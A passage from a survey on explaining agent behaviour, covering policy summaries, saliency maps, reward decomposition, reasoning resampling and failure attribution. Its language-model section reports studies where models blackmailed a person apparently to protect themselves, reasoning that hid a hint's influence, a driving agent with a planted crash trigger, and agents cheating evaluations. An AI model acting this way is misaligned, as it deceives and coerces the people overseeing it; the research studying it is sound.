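| Parcel | Time, short minus long | Slips, short minus long | Total | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +4 | −2 | +2 | Short |
| Fragile | +4 | −6 | −2 | Long |
| Average | +4 | −4 | 0 | |

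The robot prefers one route by 2 points every time, and the kind of parcel determines which. On average, the time saved exactly offsets the slips, so the robot appears indifferent between the routes if one looks only at the averages.

The average also changes with the mix of parcels. If a fraction p of them is fragile, the average total is

$$4 - (2 + 4p) = 2 - 4p$$

This is zero when p is 0.5. When p is 0.01, it is 1.96, which looks like a firm preference for the short route, with no sign of an exception.

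Suppose the explainer instead subtracts the route the robot rejected from the route it chose. For ordinary parcels the differences are still +4 for time and −2 for slips, but for fragile ones they become −4 and +6. With equal numbers of each, the averages are 0 for time and +2 for slips, so the robot seems to be avoiding slips and ignoring time. Both sets of averages are calculated correctly, but they suggest different objectives, and neither matches the robot's actual objective.

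Averaging each kind of parcel separately would solve the problem, but an explainer would only think to do this if they already suspected that the parcel matters. Video clips are less prone to the problem because they show individual deliveries. A viewer can work out the rule from them if they notice the parcels, but otherwise will just see the robot sometimes go one way and sometimes the other.

An explanation of one fragile parcel's delivery gives the right reason for the robot's long route. But if only one parcel in a hundred is fragile, a supervisor who generalises from that delivery will expect the long route every time and will usually be wrong. Delivery of an ordinary parcel is typical, but it doesn't distinguish this robot from one that always takes the shortest corridor. The supervisor would learn more from one delivery of each kind than from either alone or the average of both. Finding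 that pair requires searching many situations, and understanding it requires examining each delivery closely.

### Adding saliency maps to a summary

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2020), in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, tested whether people benefit from both local and global explanations. They recruited 134 people online and divided them into four groups. Two groups watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, which picks important moments that differ from one another, and two watched clips chosen at random from the agent's play. Within each pair, one group also saw a green saliency map laid over the video.

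Every group that saw a single-case explanation also saw a summary. Huber and colleagues point out that a saliency map explains a particular state, so somebody always has to decide which states to show. They used random selection to represent having no deliberate choice, and it favours common situations because the agent spends more time in them.

The three agents played Pacman with different rewards. One received the normal game score, in which pills, power pills and ghosts all earn points. Another received a reward only for eating power pills. The third received the normal score but lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Each summary had five clips, with ten states before and after the chosen moment. A black mask hid the score so that viewers could not read off which agent was winning.

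In the first task, participants described each agent's strategy and selected up to three objects that mattered most to the agent. They gained a point for each correct object and lost points for wrong ones. In the second task, they saw two agents at a time and chose the one they would want to play on their behalf.

| Clips | Score for choosing objects | Better agent chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 54% |
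| Random, with saliency maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.5 | 70% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with saliency maps | 2.55 | 71% |

The choice of clips made a clear difference to the first task, with or without maps. In the second, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were significantly better than random ones only when neither had maps. Adding maps made no significant difference to either score. With random clips, the improvement in choosing the better agent was close to significant (p = 0.062), but the score for objects was only half as high with maps as without them. The p-value for the object comparison is 0.965, which indicates that the test looked only for an improvement and could not have detected harm.

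The maps may have helped people describe the agents' strategies, a benefit the scores partly missed. Among people who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, those who also had maps averaged 2.13 points for their descriptions, against 1.50 for those without, although this difference too fell short of significance (p = 0.088). Most of the improvement came from noticing that the agents responded mainly to the area around Pacman. People who watched HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips were better at naming what each agent was after, such as power pills, so the clips mattered more for a supervisor interested in the agent's objective. A map of what influences an agent may not show its goal, and Huber and colleagues suspect that their agents did not respond directly to the objects they were pursuing.

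The saliency maps also had practical problems. They changed constantly as the video played, and fewer than a third of participants' reasons mentioned them. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its map was spread over much of the screen. They assumed the agent was considering more information, when it had not yet learned which information was important. The maps were also almost the same whichever action they explained, so they could not show why an agent had turned left rather than right. These are problems with these particular saliency maps, and a clearer explanation of each moment might have done better.

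### Adding reward decomposition

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) replaced the saliency maps with bar charts that split the agent's Q-values by type of reward. Earlier evidence gave some reason to expect this to work better. Huber and colleagues describe a study by Anderson and colleagues in which reward decomposition significantly improved people's understanding of an agent's strategy, while saliency maps had only a marginal effect.

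The design again had four groups. Two saw moments chosen by HIGHLIGHTS, and two saw moments sampled at random from the agent's play. One group in each pair also got the bar charts. After screening, 127 participants remained in a study of driving agents and 159 in a study of Pacman agents. For each pair of reward types, such as speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants answered which one the agent prioritized or whether it was indifferent.

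In both studies, people with bar charts did significantly better than people without them, however the moments were chosen. HIGHLIGHTS clips helped more than random clips only in Pacman. Adding bar charts to HIGHLIGHTS clips was not significantly better overall than adding them to random clips in either study. This nearly reverses the previous result, in which the choice of moments mattered but the extra information about each moment mostly didn't.

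The task probably accounts for much of the reversal. Participants had to rank types of reward by how much the agent prioritized them, and the charts showed the expected reward of each type. Septon and colleagues acknowledge that reward decomposition may have suited the task so well that choosing better moments could add little. They also suggest the driving agents had few distinct ways to behave, so important moments looked much like ordinary ones.

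People without bar charts watched videos, whereas people with charts saw still images of the same moments, because a chart applies to one state and takes time to read. Still images may have been a handicap because they leave out what happened before and after, but they also give the viewer longer to study a single decision. The study can't separate the effect of the charts from that of the format. A group that saw still images without charts would have helped. The comparison between HIGHLIGHTS and random moments does not have this problem, because the groups being compared saw the same format.

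### When the priorities are close

Septon and colleagues argue that the combination did help where an agent's priorities were close together. One driving agent, called Fast and Furious, earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. One of the Pacman agents had only slightly higher Q-values for eating blue ghosts, the ones Pacman can eat after taking a power pill, than for eating normal pills. The table shows how often each group identified the higher priority:

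| What participants saw | Speed over lane changes | Blue ghosts over normal pills |
|---|---|---|
| Videos of random moments | 18% | 12% |
| Videos of HIGHLIGHTS moments | 26% | 30% |
| Stills of random moments, with charts | 44% | 20% |
| Stills of HIGHLIGHTS moments, with charts | 55% | 31% |

This is weak evidence. Each question had three possible answers, so guessing would be right about 33% of the time, and no group did better than that for the Pacman agent. People who watched videos of the driving agent did worse than guessing, perhaps because lane changes are easier to see than speed changes. The combination led by 11 percentage points for that agent, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 41–69% with HIGHLIGHTS and 34–54% without. With seven agents across the two studies, a couple of differences like these could easily arise by chance.

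### What counts as the right answer

Experimenters have to know what the agent is pursuing to mark such answers, and the rewards used in training are not a reliable guide. One Pacman agent received 1 point for a normal pill, 5 for a power pill and at least 20 for a blue ghost, but it concentrated on normal pills because the maze contains so many of them. Septon and colleagues therefore determined the Pacman agents' priorities by examining their Q-values and actions over several full games.

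That is better than trusting the rewards, but it favoured participants with bar charts, who saw the same kind of numbers that the experimenters had used to decide the right answers. For the driving agents, the right answers seem to follow the size of the rewards, which is riskier. If an agent had few chances to speed up, for example, a large reward for doing so might not have influenced its behaviour much.

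The charts may also overstate how much reward of each type the agent will actually get, because Septon and colleagues updated the Q-values for each type separately. In experiments by Juozapaitis and colleagues, this approach produced high values for gold that the agent never collected. The Q-values are still relevant to the agent's priorities, since it adds them together to choose its actions.

Charts could also leave out the delivery robot's rare exception. If one parcel in a hundred is fragile, eight random visits to the junction would probably all involve ordinary parcels, and every chart would show a gain in time that outweighs the risk of slipping. Picking moments by the gap in Q-values wouldn't help, because the gap is 2 points for both kinds of parcel. An algorithm that also selected for variety might include a fragile one, if its measure of similarity included what the robot was carrying.

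### Naming the goal from a single decision

Towers asked people more directly to name an unknown agent's goal from an explanation of one decision. He trained four Pacman agents with different rewards. The first earned a point for each dot it ate, and the second earned a point for each power pill or ghost. The third gained half a point for every step it survived, and the fourth lost half a point for every step, so its best strategy was to get caught as soon as possible.

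Each of 100 participants answered 16 questions, four for each of four kinds of explanation. They saw a moment from the game and an explanation of what the agent did there, then chose among the four goals, so guessing would give 25%. The explanations were:

- a video of what the agent had done after a similar moment in the past;
- a sentence written by a language model to summarise the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps;
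- a description of the agent's next action;
- a saliency map made with SARFA, the method of Puri and colleagues.

The table gives the overall accuracy and the number of correct answers for each goal, out of about 100:

| Explanation | Overall | Eat dots | Eat power pills and ghosts | Survive | Lose a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment | 53.0% | 41 | 69 | 58 | 45 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 34.9% | 31 | 31 | 27 | 51 |
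| Next action | 28.7% | 25 | 18 | 46 | 26 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 27 | 21 | 27 | 16 |

The poor result for the next action is unsurprising because in nine of the 20 moments Towers used, agents with different goals shared the same best action. Participants also tended to choose "survive" or "eat dots" whatever the agent was doing, possibly because both are sensible goals in Pacman. That tendency would explain the one higher score in that row.

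People did better than guessing with the summaries of expected rewards mainly because one agent was easy to identify. Only the agent that was trying to die expected negative rewards, so anyone who noticed a minus sign could pick it out. For the other three goals, people were right 30% of the time, slightly below the 33% they would get by using the sign to rule out "lose a life" and guessing among the rest. A reader who knew how often each reward occurs could have learned more from the summaries, since dots come every few steps and power pills and ghosts much less often, but few participants seem to have used this.

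SARFA's maps helped chess players by highlighting the pieces involved in a good move. In Pacman, people had to infer the agent's goal from what influenced the network, and they often got it wrong. They mistook the agent that was trying to die for a dot-eater 37 times and identified it correctly 16 times.

Videos were by far the best of the four, but people still got almost half the questions wrong. They mistook the dot-eating agent for the one pursuing power pills and ghosts more often than they identified it correctly, 46 times versus 41. In a few seconds of play, an agent that eats every dot may well eat a power pill too, and only a longer or different clip would show that it wasn't looking for one.

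None of the four explanations was a policy summary, so the study doesn't show whether a summary would have done better. It does suggest that people learn more about an agent's goal from a stretch of behaviour than from one action or a map of one image. The explanations differed in format as well as content, so some of the advantage may have come from using video.

### Letting people ask for cases

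In all these studies, HIGHLIGHTS and the experimenters chose what people saw. A user who suspects that the kind of parcel matters might do better by asking to see fragile parcels. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system that allows such requests. The user describes a situation, the system finds matching clips in a library of the agent's recorded behaviour, and the user can then refine the description.

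A query specifies how the clip should start, how it should end and, optionally, a condition on what happens in between. Users select these from menus of terms that an expert has defined in advance, such as "in lane 1" or "behind a car". The version for a driving simulator allows 30,000 queries. When Amitai and colleagues let people write freely in pilot studies, many requests, such as "The Frog can jump longer", were too vague to search for.

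The system translates each query into linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing how conditions change over time. Suppose a supervisor asks for deliveries that start at the junction with a fragile parcel, stay on dry floor, and end at the customer's door. The query would be

$$(\text{junction} \wedge \text{fragile} \wedge \text{dry}) \;\wedge\; X(\text{dry}\ U\ \text{door})$$

Here ∧ means "and", X means "from the next step", and U means "until". The system turns the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the recording step by step and signals when it finds a match. It reads forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards from there to find where the clip starts. Searching took about 0.2 seconds on average, less than it took to build the automaton or produce the video.

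The supervisor could then search for deliveries of fragile parcels across a wet floor. If the first search finds many deliveries and this one finds none, the robot probably avoids wet floors when carrying fragile parcels. An ordinary summary doesn't let people look for exceptions this way.

But if both searches return nothing, the supervisor has learned only that the library contains no fragile parcels. A query that specifies the ending can also hide failures. One participant wanted to see whether an agent could get from one lane to another, and the experimenter had to explain that the system would show only clips in which the agent succeeded. A supervisor who wants to know how often fragile parcels arrive safely should therefore specify the parcel but not the ending.

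### What people found by asking

Amitai and colleagues' first study tested whether people without training in logic could use the menus. Forty people took part, and the researchers excluded two from the analysis for finishing suspiciously quickly. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched queries to videos and to written descriptions, choosing from four options. About 90% of answers were correct on four of the six questions, and participants did better than guessing on all six. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. Ignoring the condition matters more here, because the condition is often what the user wants to learn about.

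The second study tested whether queries helped people find a fault. The experimenters combined two driving policies into one agent. It drove normally until it was in the second lane with another car directly below it on the screen, and from then on it tried to crash into other cars. Participants had to find out which condition triggered this change in the agent's goal.

Thirteen graduate students with some knowledge of AI first watched two clips of the fault and proposed possible triggers. Eight then investigated with ASQ-IT, and the other five looked through 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. An exact answer scored 3 points and a partly correct one scored 1. In the first stage, people could propose several triggers, and a list that included the exact one scored 2.

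| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS-DIV (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed the exact trigger at first | 2 | 4 |
| Gave the exact trigger as final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average score at first | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average final score | 1.9 | 1.4 |

People using ASQ-IT improved, while those using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV got worse. Three HIGHLIGHTS-DIV users replaced the correct trigger with a more general one that was only partly right. People in this group could not request the clips that would have shown which trigger was right, and the clips they got often showed the moments just before a crash but not the event that caused it. In an earlier exercise with a list of four possible triggers, they had mostly picked the one they saw most often. ASQ-IT users could test each trigger in turn, and all of them found the right one.

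Still, the difference in exact final answers, four of eight people against one of five, could easily be chance. The scoring also exaggerates the decline. Three people in the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV group started with 2 points for a list that included the right answer, but the final answer had to be a single trigger, so their scores could only rise to 3 or fall. The paper's first author sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have influenced how they searched.

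The participants' behaviour is more informative than the scores. One ASQ-IT user wrongly thought at first that the agent sped up when it fell behind other cars, but identified the exact trigger after watching 72 clips from nine queries. A fixed set of clips probably couldn't have supported that process unless it happened to include the right comparisons.

Asking questions takes effort, though, and users must have an idea of what to ask. They would not query fragile parcels unless they suspected that these mattered, and could not if the expert had left parcel type out of the menus. Amitai and colleagues suggest that users start with a HIGHLIGHTS summary for a general impression and then use queries to examine particular behaviour. This seems sensible, since a surprising clip can prompt a question and a query can show whether the behaviour recurs, but they have not tested using the two in this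 order.

### Why satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy

Asking people whether an explanation helped is much easier than testing what they learned, but the two measures agree only sometimes. In the object-choosing task, Huber's participants were more satisfied with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips than with random ones and scored higher with them. Adding saliency maps to the random clips barely changed satisfaction, at 3.12 out of 5 against 3.17, but halved the score for choosing objects.

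The Pacman experiment by Septon and colleagues had a similar result. Three of the four groups gave almost identical satisfaction ratings, between 5.34 and 5.39 out of 7. Two of these groups had bar charts and the third had only HIGHLIGHTS videos, yet the groups with charts identified the agents' priorities significantly more often. A developer who relied on the ratings would have seen no reason to add the charts. In the driving study, accuracy differed between the groups but ratings did not.

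Towers found that people's confidence, their sense of having understood, and how easy they found the task were only weakly related to whether they identified the right goal. Accuracy did not improve with practice either. It stayed at around 31%, while the time participants took fell from about 30 seconds on the first question to 15 on the last. They never found out which of their answers were right, so they had little basis for adjusting their confidence.

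In the ASQ-IT study, most participants adjusted their confidence sensibly after checking their ideas against new clips, although one became more confident in an answer that was only partly right. With 13 participants, the study only weakly suggests that people judge their understanding better when they can look for evidence against it.

Accuracy can also mislead, because it depends on how often the test includes fragile parcels. If one parcel in a hundred is fragile, a person who always predicts the short route will score 99% on random deliveries, and so will a surrogate policy that does the same. That person will score only 50%, no better than guessing, on a test where half the questions involve fragile parcels.

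## Language-model agents: tokens, reasoning steps, tool calls and transcripts

A language model trained by reinforcement learning to reason and use tools fits the standard description of an agent. Its state is the text so far, including any tool outputs. Each action is a token, a word or part of a word, and the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. One solution to a maths problem can contain thousands of these actions, most of which few people want explained.

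Suppose a language model dispatches the delivery robot. It reads a request, writes some reasoning, calls a tool that looks up the parcel, and then calls another tool that sends the robot off. An explainer could choose any of these units:

| Unit | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or part of a word | "long" |
| Sentence of reasoning | One statement in the model's written working | "The parcel is fragile, so a slip would cost 30." |
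| Tool call | One request to another program | Looking up the parcel |
| Turn | Everything the model writes before a tool, a user or another agent responds | The reasoning and the request to look up the parcel |
| Transcript | The whole run | Everything from the customer's request to the delivery |

When a single token settles a decision, the reasoning before it is usually a better place to look for an explanation. If the dispatcher has written "take the", the next word determines the route, but the earlier reasoning has usually made one word almost certain by then.

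### What training rewards

Training most often rewards the whole run, as with the software-repair models whose reward depends on passing tests. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, generates several runs at the same task and compares their rewards. In its standard form, every token the model wrote in run i gets the same score, which serves as an estimate of its advantage:

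$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one of four runs passes the tests and earns 1 while the others earn 0, every token in the successful run gets +1.73 and every token in the others gets −0.58. A mistake the agent made and then corrected in the successful run also gets +1.73. Designers can reward individual steps instead, but they have to define a step and find a way to judge each one.

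The reward is assigned to the transcript and training adjusts the probabilities of tokens, but most questions people ask are about units between the two, such as a sentence or a tool call. Finding out how much one of these mattered requires further experiments.

### Resampling a sentence of reasoning

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Anchors* for explaining written reasoning one sentence at a time, because sentences are more coherent than tokens and less likely than paragraphs to mix several steps. They chose ten hard maths problems that a 14-billion-parameter model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

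To measure how much a sentence matters, they:

1. keep the text up to just before the sentence and let the model finish the solution 100 times;
2. keep the text up to and including the sentence and do the same;
3. drop any continuation from the first group that begins with a sentence of similar meaning;
4. compare the final answers of the two groups.

If $A$ is the final answer with sentence $S$ in place, and $A'$ is the answer when the model writes a different sentence $T$ there, then

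$$\text{importance}(S) = D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\not\approx$ means "differs in meaning from". Suppose the continuations without the sentence split evenly between two answers, and 90% of those with it reach the first answer. The importance is then 0.51. A sentence that doesn't affect the answers scores 0.

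In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was heading toward an answer of 20. The right answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits (110). From sentence 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model began converting the number to decimal and then to binary, and the share rose sharply.

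An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the conversion at that point. Across the 20 solutions, the older method gave the highest scores to sentences that carried out calculations, while resampling gave higher scores to sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. This makes sense because once the model decides to convert the number, the arithmetic mostly follows.

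The evidence for this pattern comes mainly from one model and ten problems. Bogdan and colleagues also measured how sentences affect one another by blocking the model's attention to each sentence in turn. The results agreed only weakly with those from resampling (average rank correlation 0.20). Resampling also takes a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, a solution of average length requires about 14,400 continuations.

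### Written reasoning as response and as explanation

An agent's written reasoning is part of its behaviour, so someone can ask why a particular sentence appeared. The reasoning also reads like an explanation of what the agent does next. That explanation is faithful if it reflects what led to the answer or action.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested the reasons models state in a scenario where they sometimes blackmail a person, apparently to protect themselves. They collected 20 transcripts ending in blackmail from each of four models and resampled every sentence 100 times. Because a model may return to a removed idea later, they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning.

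Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", took about one to four attempts to remove. Removing them completely hardly changed what the models did, and their importance scores were only around 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more. Macar and colleagues conclude that the statements about survival were mostly rationalisations.

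This is good evidence that the sentences did not drive the decision. It is weaker evidence about the motive, because the scenario still gave the model a reason to protect itself, and a model can be influenced by something in the prompt without mentioning it, as another of their experiments shows. They gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "a professor thinks the answer is B", and selected 40 questions where the hint raised the share of hinted answers by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they found a solution that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer portions of that solution into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish.

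The more of the solution Macar and colleagues copied, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait", which often comes before the model reconsiders, appeared 30% less often in hinted solutions. So the written reasoning helped produce the answer, but a reader would not have learned from it why it leaned towards B. The experiment does not show how common this is, because the researchers selected cases where it happened.

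The result also depends on how an experimenter changes the reasoning. Handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail had almost no effect, whereas sentences of similar meaning that the model produced at the same point in its reasoning cut blackmail by up to 100%. Someone who tried only handwritten sentences might wrongly conclude that the reasoning didn't affect the decision.

Written reasoning is therefore best treated first as a response. It can be used to support a particular explanatory claim once someone has changed the relevant part of the reasoning and seen the behaviour change. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that earlier tests of faithfulness almost all used proprietary models or a single family of open-weight ones, so their results may not generalise.

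### Finding the step where a run went wrong

When an agent fails, developers usually want to know which step to fix. Who&When, a benchmark for this task, contains 184 failed runs by teams of language-model agents. A step in these runs is usually one agent's turn. Annotators marked the responsible agent and the decisive error. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive error as the earliest erroneous step whose correction would have made the run succeed.

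In one run, the agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table containing one of the lists. At step 16, another agent compared the lists but left out the film in tenth place, and at step 19 the team answered five instead of six. Because the table was correct, the decisive error is at step 16, three steps before the wrong answer.

To find such errors, DeFA has a language model map which steps use information from which earlier ones. The model then lists suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and how later steps handled them, and chooses the decisive error. DeFA does not rerun the task, so it only predicts that a correction would have worked.

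Deng and colleagues compared DeFA with simpler ways of asking the same model, GLM-5.2. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Who&When:

| Method | Agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 62.5 | 17.9 | 68.5 |
| One step at a time | 46.7 | 27.2 | 60.9 |
| Repeatedly halving the transcript | 54.9 | 31.5 | 60.9 |
| DeFA | 72.3 | 52.7 | 71.7 |

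Identifying the agent responsible for a failure is easier than identifying the step, because an agent usually takes several turns and picking any of them gives the right agent. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that the two kinds of accuracy need not rise together. Methods that read the transcript one step at a time find the exact step more often than methods that read it all at once, but they find the right agent less often. The method in *FALAT* (2026) correctly identifies 68.0% of agents and 46.0% of steps when software designed the team of agents. When people designed the team, it identifies 73.0% of agents but only 29.1% of steps. The agent figures alone would therefore mislead a developer about which runs are harder to debug.

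DeFA's advantage nearly disappears if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct. An answer that close may be good enough when a run is long, since it saves a developer from reading everything, but it is little help when a run is short, because three steps on either side makes a window of seven.

Some evidence suggests that the diagnoses are useful. When Deng and colleagues fed them into a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own diagnoses.

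### Errors planted by experimenters

Annotators can be wrong about what would have fixed a run. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark, avoids this problem by using planted errors. Each failed run repeats the beginning of a successful run exactly and then introduces an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark includes only cases where the error turned success into failure. This gives 12,326 failed runs with a known cause. On 300 of the text-based ones, DeFA identified the exact step of the error 80.3% of the time, compared with 69.7% for the same model reading the whole transcript at once.

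These scores look much better than those on Who&When, but planted errors can leave traces that make them easy to spot. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple word-frequency classifier to score each step's reasoning without seeing the task or the other steps. It picked out the planted error in all 311 runs of one agent system and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another. In one of these runs, the agent declared a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step had noted that the book wasn't there. The classifier found this mistake from the wording of a single step, although a person would need to compare the two steps to see it.

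In the first system, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the planted error in 310 of the 311 runs. Models that Xu and Gao trained on the benchmark's labels scored almost 100%. When Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps, these models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while models without this training lost at most 9. Deng and colleagues did not train their models on the labels, so the missing reasoning probably affected their results less.

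On a third benchmark, which mixes planted and natural errors, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of the planted errors and 54.5% of the natural ones. Developers have to fix natural errors, so a high score on planted ones is a poor guide to which method they should use.

### Replaying tool calls

Tool calls often change something outside the model, such as a database, so an experimenter can replay them. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) replayed the tool calls of agents serving simulated airline and shop customers. After each call that changed the database, they checked whether the correct actions could still produce the required final state. The decisive step is the first call that makes that state unreachable, such as cancelling a booking that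 the agent cannot restore.

Only 66 of 596 failures by one model (11%) had a decisive step that replay could confirm. In the rest, the agent stopped or passed the customer to a human while it could still have completed the task. For these failures, the benchmark marks the point where the agent gave up, which is usually at the end of the run. A rule that always names the last step, without reading the run, was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs. It did little better than chance on failures with a confirmed decisive step.

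The share of failures with a decisive step varied widely. For the same model, it was 36% with airline customers and 2% with shop customers. For GPT-4.1 on a newer version of the benchmark, it was 63% with shop customers and 87% with telecom customers. Developers can't assume that a failed run contains a decisive step. If an agent gave up too soon, they need to explain why it never made the necessary calls, and that explanation may involve many turns.

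People also disagree about where runs go wrong. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16% were marked by all three and 56% by only one. Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. For example, one expert might expect a web search first, while another would accept starting with code. Experts may also have missed some steps, since the runs by human-designed agent teams averaged 33 steps.

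In and colleagues suggest ranking steps by how many experts blame them, so that developers fix the least disputed errors first. They argue that language models seemed bad at identifying the step to blame because benchmarks counted only one answer as correct. Models reproduced the experts' ranking much better than chance, but a ranking earns partial credit, so these scores are not comparable with exact-step accuracy.

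### Summarising many transcripts

A single agent transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, and an evaluation may produce thousands of transcripts. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that uses language models to search them. Transluce, the organisation behind Docent, describes a common procedure in its documentation (*Analysis Plans*). A model reads each transcript separately and answers a question, such as whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. Another step then groups the answers by cause. Users can keep subdividing the groups until each describes a problem specific enough to fix.

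Docent lets users choose what to look for, which a HIGHLIGHTS summary does not. ASQ-IT also offers this choice, but Docent's users can ask in ordinary language. Because the model reads every transcript, it can also find a rare event that a small sample would miss.

In one example from *Introducing Docent*, an analysis with Docent showed that agents on a coding benchmark were trying to use software packages that weren't installed. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%, so its low score had partly reflected its environment, which the score alone couldn't have shown. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes using transcripts to find agents that cheated in evaluations.

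Clustering can also show how a whole set of agents tends to behave. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) used a language model to describe every run under six headings, including how the agent checked its work, and then grouped the descriptions. In about three quarters of runs, the agent checked only the format of its answer. Stronger instructions to verify the answer raised the share of runs in which the agent compared it with a reference from 19% to only 22%.

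Findings like these depend on the model describing each run correctly. In *How to Interpret Agent Behavior*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared how a person and a model sorted descriptions of agents into ten kinds of action, such as planning and retrieving information. The model and the person scored 0.74 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Two people scored 0.87. But the check used 20 sentences from research papers, which are tidier than an agent's own transcript, so accuracy on real runs could be lower.

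Gao and colleagues then used a model to label 100 runs by each of three agent systems. In the runs by SWE-Agent, which fixes software, 29.5% of the labelled passages showed the agent acting and 15.7% showed it reasoning. For HyperAgent, which does similar work, the figures were 17.3% and 24.0%. These percentages allow a quick comparison, but they leave out the order of events. An agent that plans once and then acts could have the same percentages as one that acts first and plans only after something goes wrong.

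*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) makes a similar point about error rates. Two agents can have the same error rate even if one makes many errors and recovers quickly from each, while the other makes one error that sets off a long series. The study therefore also measures how often an agent recovers and how long its streaks of errors last. It takes the median over hundreds of runs because a single run may be unusual.

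False alarms are also a problem when the behaviour is rare. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that flags runs in which the model's internal activity looks unusual, and set it to flag 10% of successful runs. If 1% of all runs fail, only about 6% of its alerts are real failures. A language model that searches transcripts for rare cheating could have the same problem, and clustering its mistakes would produce a convincing category of behaviour that the agents hardly ever showed. Docent keeps the prompt, input and output of each step of an analysis, so a user can open the transcripts behind a cluster and check them.

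## Choosing the unit

When a supervisor asks for an explanation of the delivery robot, the explainer must choose between explaining one turn, part of a delivery, a skill or the robot's behaviour in general. Five criteria can guide the choice. The unit should fit the question, be in proportion to what it explains, be something people recognise and be faithful to the agent, and the explanation should still hold if the behaviour is divided differently. These criteria are an untested proposal. The experiments that support parts of this proposal studied how people judge causes and perceive everyday activity, not how they understand agents.

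### The question

An accurate explanation of a single turn can answer "Why did the robot turn left and not right?" but not "Can we trust it with fragile parcels?", because the second question is about every fragile parcel the robot might carry.

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed research on how people explain things to one another. A main finding is that people ask why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil), and often leave the foil unsaid. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" might mean "rather than leave it closed", "rather than the window" or "rather than Michael opening it". "Because she was hot" is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if it is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would explain that too.

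The foil also affects the size of the unit. If the supervisor wonders why the robot took the long route rather than the short one, the explanation only needs to cover the turn at the junction. If the foil is leaving the parcel for a human colleague, the explanation has to begin earlier, when the robot accepted the job. Miller quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's requirement that fact and foil should have largely similar histories, so that the differences stand out. This suggests starting the unit where the two histories diverge.

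Miller also describes four kinds of question distinguished by Van Bouwel and Weber. The examples and units in this table apply their scheme to the robot:

| Kind of question | Example | Suitable unit |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact | How did the parcel come to be at the door? | The whole episode |
| Contrast between properties | Why did the robot take the long route and not the short one? | One action |
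| Contrast between objects | Why did this robot take the long route when that one took the short route? | Both robots' policies at the junction |
| Contrast between times | Why the long route today and the short one yesterday? | Two actions in different states |

Van Bouwel and Weber reject the view that every plain question has an implicit foil. They think such questions call for an unbroken causal chain, so asking "rather than what?" won't always help.

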